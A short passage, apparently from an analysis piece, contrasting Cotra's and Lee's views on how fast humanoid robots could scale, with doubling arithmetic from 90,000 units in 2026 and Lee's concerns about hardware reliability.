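Cotra thinks that robots mainly lack intelligence, which is improving quickly, and that more advanced AI might find a route that doesn't depend on humanoids. Lee thinks that their bodies, especially their hands, are also far from good enough, and that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years. The shorter timetable is arithmetically possible. If production doubled every year from Bank of America's 90,000 in 2026, it would reach about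 92 million a year in 2036, without any robot helping to build another. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once mass production has begun, but considers reliability hard to predict. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory, and customers will not keep doubling their orders for it.
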